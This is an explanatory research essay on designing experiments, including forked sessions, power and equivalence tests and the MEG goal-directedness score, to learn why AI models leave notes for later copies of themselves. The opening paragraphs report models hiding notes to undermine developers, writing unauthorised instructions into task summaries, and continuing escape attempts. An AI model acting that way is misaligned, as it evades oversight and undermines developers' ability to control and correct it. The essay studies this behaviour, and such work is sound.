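Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that left notes for later copies of themselves. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's account of tests by the research organisation Apollo Research, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. The prompts had invited this kind of reasoning, and the attempts would probably not have worked. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in September 2026 that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue a task after a context reset. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour.

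These reports show what the models wrote, but a model could have addressed a note to a later instance because it was trying to finish a task, trying to preserve its own behaviour or imitating stories about AI. The later instance's response to the note doesn't show which explanation is right. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's observation that when Claude Opus 4 believed it had already started an attempt to escape from the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. An instance that deferential would follow a note whatever the writer's purpose.

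The most useful contrast would be to fork the session just before the model writes a note containing an unauthorised instruction, then tell some copies that the same model will continue the work and others that an equally capable model from another company will. Both readers should have the same task and follow notes equally often. If the model leaves the instruction only for its own later instance, this suggests that it wants to preserve its own behaviour. If it leaves the instruction for both readers, the experimenter can tell further copies that the rest of the task no longer counts. The model should then stop leaving the instruction if it was meant to help finish the task, but would probably still leave it if it was writing from habit or imitating a story.

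## Measuring the difference and reading a null result

An experiment with forked sessions produces hundreds of notes, and two copies of the same session rarely word a note the same way. The experimenter has to turn the notes into numbers, run enough copies to detect a difference that matters, and work out what it means if no difference appears.

### Turning notes into data

A coding scheme is a list of what to record about each note. For an assistant that may recommend a software library, the list could include whether the assistant stored anything, which library it recommended, how many facts the note contains that the later session needs, and how long the note is. The experimenter should fix this list, and choose the main measure from it, before seeing any results. Anyone who compares 20 unrelated features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference by luck alone.

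A program can count words and look up library names. Other measures need human coders or a language model as judge, and neither should see which condition a note came from. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used blind model judges on several kinds of free text in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to learn each model's preferences. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the piece won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in that outcome. Three judge models compared the two resulting pieces in both orders without seeing the promised outcome, and the majority decided. Another blind model compared a sample of the pairs on a fixed list of qualities, such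 as depth of argument.

Keeping coders blind to the condition is harder when they read memory notes, because a note may reveal the condition with an opening like "nobody will read this, but". The experimenter can remove such remarks before coding and ask the coders to guess the condition. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they are not blind to it.

Comparing write rates can miss a change in content. Suppose 60% of copies recommend library A to a normal reader, 60% recommend library B to a reader with the opposite goal, and the rest write nothing in either case. The write rate is the same for both readers even though the recommendation changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares whole distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average.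 With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. In this example it is 0.6.

The same paper estimated an agent's action probabilities from how often it took each action over repeated runs, rather than from the probabilities the model assigned to its final answer, which approach 1 once the model has finished reasoning. The same applies to notes, so the experimenter needs many copies. Two samples from one distribution differ slightly by chance, so the divergence is positive even when the condition has no effect. To allow for this, the experimenter can shuffle the condition labels many times and see how often the shuffled data give a divergence as large as the real one.

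### How many forks to run

Suppose the assistant writes a recommendation in 30% of forks when a later session will load it and in 20% when none will. To detect this difference at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that 80% of such experiments would find it, the number of forks in each condition must be about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

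The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, that the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Write rates | Forks needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | about 20 |
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 25% and 20% | about 1,090 |

This formula treats the forks as independent. If all 580 came from one session, the experimenter would get a precise estimate for that session but learn little about any other. A better design uses 290 different sessions, with one copy of each in each condition. Comparing the copies in pairs often requires fewer sessions. If 15% of pairs contain a recommendation only in the copy where a later session will load it, and 5% only in the other copy, about 150 pairs are enough.

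### Showing that a difference is small

If an experiment finds no significant difference, the difference may be zero or the experiment may be too small to detect it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether shrinking a model harms its accuracy, includes a commitment made before the tests that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". To show equivalence, the experimenter chooses a margin in advance and tests whether the data rule out any larger difference.

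The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the difference is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. The table below covers hypothetical experiments of three sizes, each with write rates of 26% and 24% and a margin of 10 percentage points either way.

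| Forks in each condition | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −15 to +19 | −12 to +16 | no | no |
| 300 | −5 to +9 | −4 to +8 | no | yes |
| 5,000 | +0.3 to +3.7 | +0.6 to +3.4 | yes | yes |

The smallest experiment is inconclusive, while the largest shows a real difference that is still too small to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026) reported a similar result when it compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models compared passed the equivalence test.

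The margin needs a justification. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. For notes, the margin should depend on how large a difference the developer would act on. If an assistant runs 10,000 sessions a day, a difference of 2 percentage points is 200 notes a day, which may matter a great deal if the notes contain unauthorised instructions.

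Showing equivalence within a narrower margin requires more forks. If the true rate is 25% in both conditions, an experimenter needs about 320 forks per condition to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 1,280 per condition for 5 points.

Some researchers report the narrowest margin that their data support instead of choosing one beforehand. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even trivial effects statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also derives its margins from the data, but claims only to rule out effects of that size or larger, not to show equivalence. It calls one replication inconclusive because, although the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), the data could rule out only effects above 0.43.

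### Scoring how well a goal predicts the writing

A difference in write rates shows that the writing depends on the reader, but it doesn't measure how well a particular goal explains the writing. MacDermott and colleagues measure that with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a prediction of the system's behavior that assumes it pursues a given goal with one that assumes it chooses at random.

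The prediction from the goal should not assume that the system is perfect. MEG therefore considers every level of success that the system could achieve, and for each level takes the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice between options $d$ with utility $U$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d'])}$$

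where $\beta$ is how strongly the choice follows the goal. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and a large positive $\beta$ makes the best option almost certain. If there are $k$ options and the system's real policy is $\pi$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

If what the system observes affects the payoffs, the prediction may also depend on those observations. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the gains in prediction for each decision.

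In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average log probability for what the mouse does is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$. A random guess gets $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The score is the difference, $0.19$. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

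A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ would predict its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention giving the score a minus sign when a policy does worse than chance, but they use the unsigned version. If the goal is unknown, they try many possible goals and take the highest score.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They mixed random moves into the best policy and scored the result for both the real reward and the best-fitting goal a search could find.

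| Probability of a random move | Score for the real reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, and used the best policy for each size. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the reward. An experiment on notes should therefore use a later task that few notes would help with. If nearly any note would help, a helpful one is weak evidence that the assistant was trying to help.

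The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this behavior well. With one goal square, the search found a goal that scored 34.3, although the real reward scored 37.8. The search can stop before finding the best goal, so its scores are lower bounds on the best goal's score.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about intermediate variables that applies to the chain from note to later action to later success. Suppose that, once we know what the reader did, the note gives no further information about whether the reader succeeded. For any goal about success, we can build a goal about the reader's action by giving each action the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Both goals give any writing policy the same average utility, so they predict the writing equally well. Some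 other goal about the action may predict it better, so the best score for the action is at least as high as the best score for success.

The experimenter can test goals about the reader's action without waiting for distant outcomes. If no such goal predicts the notes better than chance, no goal about success will either, provided that the note gives no further information about success once we know what the reader did. This condition can fail, for example when the assistant writes more in tidy projects, where later sessions also succeed more often.

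### Applying the score to notes

The following example of using MEG does not come from MacDermott and colleagues. Suppose an assistant has to recommend either library A or library B to the next session, and both notes take the same effort to write. A reader who follows the note succeeds with probability 0.8 using A and 0.3 using B. The assistant recommends A in 80% of forks. Its score for later success is 0.19, the same as the mouse's, because rescaling the utility doesn't change the score.

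Now suppose the experimenter cuts the read channel, so that no later session loads the note. The recommendation no longer affects later success, so the goal of later success predicts the recommendation no better than random guessing. The score is 0 even if the assistant still recommends A in 80% of forks. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 for any outcome a system cannot affect. The drop from 0.19 to 0 therefore follows from cutting the channel and is not evidence of why the assistant writes.

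A better test adds a second reader whose probabilities of success are reversed, at 0.3 using A and 0.8 using B, perhaps because its project runs on another operating system. The experimenter assigns equal numbers of copies to each reader, tells each copy which reader it is writing for, and calculates one score from the pooled data.

| Writer | Recommends A to the normal reader | Recommends A to the reversed reader | Score, normal reader only | Score, reversed reader only | Pooled score |
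|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Partly adapting | 80% | 40% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Adapting | 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Scoring each reader separately would not distinguish the habitual writer from the adapting one. The habitual writer makes the worse recommendation to the reversed reader in 80% of forks, and because the score is unsigned, that would count as strong evidence of a goal. In the pooled data, the habitual writer makes the better recommendation exactly half the time, so no value of $\beta$ predicts its choices better than random guessing. The adapting writer makes the better recommendation to both readers 80% of the time, so its score remains 0.19.

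The writer needs information about which reader it faces. Without it, A and B would both give an average success probability of 0.55, and every writer would score 0.

The experimenter also has to choose the outcome carefully. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always responds the same way to a given input can get the maximum score for its own outputs, because some goal will always favour exactly those outputs. Scoring an assistant on the text of its notes would therefore be pointless. Small samples also inflate the score slightly, because the experimenter uses whichever $\beta$ fits best. With 50 forks, a writer that chose at random would score about 0.01 on average.

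### Measurements in language models

A low MEG score can reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

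If random choices would earn 10 points and full use of its abilities would earn 20, a model that earned 16 would score 0.6.

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers also recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, and used this to simulate the towers it could have built. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead.

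Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, although the two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close enough that their results were uncertain. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something general about a model. Prompting the models to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are poor evidence about current models.

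The same gap could affect notes. An assistant may be able to calculate that a note with a 10% chance of being loaded isn't worth writing, but not make that calculation at the end of a long programming task. Asking for the calculation separately, as with the line loaded at random, would show whether the assistant can do it.

Looking inside a model can explain other failures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the grid-world agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In simpler grids without a key, the researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since there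 are only four possible moves. Still, the agent may sometimes have seemed to lack direction because it was pursuing the right goal with a mistaken picture of the grid.

The evidence doesn't yet show that the agent uses this map. Altering the agent's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered all the layers together. A similar study of notes might look for signs that the assistant represents whether a later session will load them, but it would also have to show that changing this representation changes the notes.

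### Does the goal exist only in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because the result depends on which goals and variables the observer puts into the model. Several of their arguments target MEG. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They say that under MEG, every mouse would then count as equally directed towards cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say that whether the mouse then counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise its choices.

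These cases seem less damaging than the rest of their argument. If every choice leads to the same utility, the score is 0 however one draws the graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the *evidence* for a goal, and a mouse's behavior in a grid without cheese is no evidence about whether it wants cheese. Cutting the read channel is uninformative for the same reason, because nobody then reads the memory.

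Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is stronger, because however many alternatives an experimenter tests, some finer distinction will always remain untested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter, because systems can carry out the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from a network's parameters which task it had learned. However, the classifier had to generalise across separately trained networks, which a study of one model's activity while it writes notes would not require.

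One reply is that a description of a system's goals can be useful without being the only one that fits. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that many similar sets of beliefs and goals might predict a system's behaviour equally well, and that there may be no fact about which set it really has. The paper concludes that this limits how specific the descriptions can be but doesn't make them meaningless. It adds that language models are harder to interpret than animals, because we can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

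Another reply is to ask how much the choice of model affects predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this for an agent that always chooses what it expects to be best and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where we observe it. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works. We want to predict which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the world fit everything we have observed, but they favour different treatments for these patients. On a scale where 1 means a good outcome is certain, the system's expected gain from choosing the second treatment over the first could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8.

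Bellot and colleagues also prove under what conditions past behaviour rules out some choices in a new situation. Roughly, this happens more often when the changed condition was already common in the data. Logs of sessions that nearly always load the notes are therefore a poor guide to what the assistant would do if loading stopped. An experiment is a better guide. The observer still chooses the variables, but once the readers and payoffs are fixed, the pooled score depends on what the assistant writes.

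### What a null result leaves open

A null result is more convincing if the same experiment can detect other effects. Zhou and Ackerman found that judges chose the piece written for a model's preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the promised outcome had no detectable effect on quality. But judges chose pieces written with a plea for effort over pieces written without one 76.8% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, they chose the piece over one written with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. The models could therefore write better or worse pieces, and the judges could detect the difference.

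Zhou and Ackerman also checked other explanations. Larger differences in preference did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models also had room to improve, because the plea for effort did better than another prompt, which itself did at least as well as the prompt with the preferred outcome. Each check has an equivalent for notes. For example, if the assistant writes in every fork because writing takes no effort, its write rate has no room to rise. The result covers only the outcomes and models they tested, which did not include the strongest models available.

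Even a well-controlled null result does not show that an assistant's notes are harmless. If training rewarded the success of later sessions, the assistant may have learned to recommend library A no matter who reads its notes. Its pooled score of 0 is correct, because the trained assistant does not change its recommendation to suit the reader. But it learned this habit because of the effect on later sessions, and its notes still have that effect.

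The experiment may also have missed the relevant effect. An assistant could recommend the library equally often in both conditions but word the recommendation more forcefully when a later session will load it, and a coding scheme that recorded only the choice of library would miss this. The assistant might also be writing for an outcome that the experiment never changed, such as a developer's opinion of its notes. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If the write rate rises from 20% to 40% in one kind of project and falls from 40% to 20% in another, the average stays at 30%. The experimenter can guard against this by planning separate comparisons for different kinds of project.

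A null result can also occur because the assistants disbelieved the message or recognised a test, or because there was too little data. With 50 forks in each condition, an experiment would miss a real difference between write rates of 30% and 20% about four times out of five.
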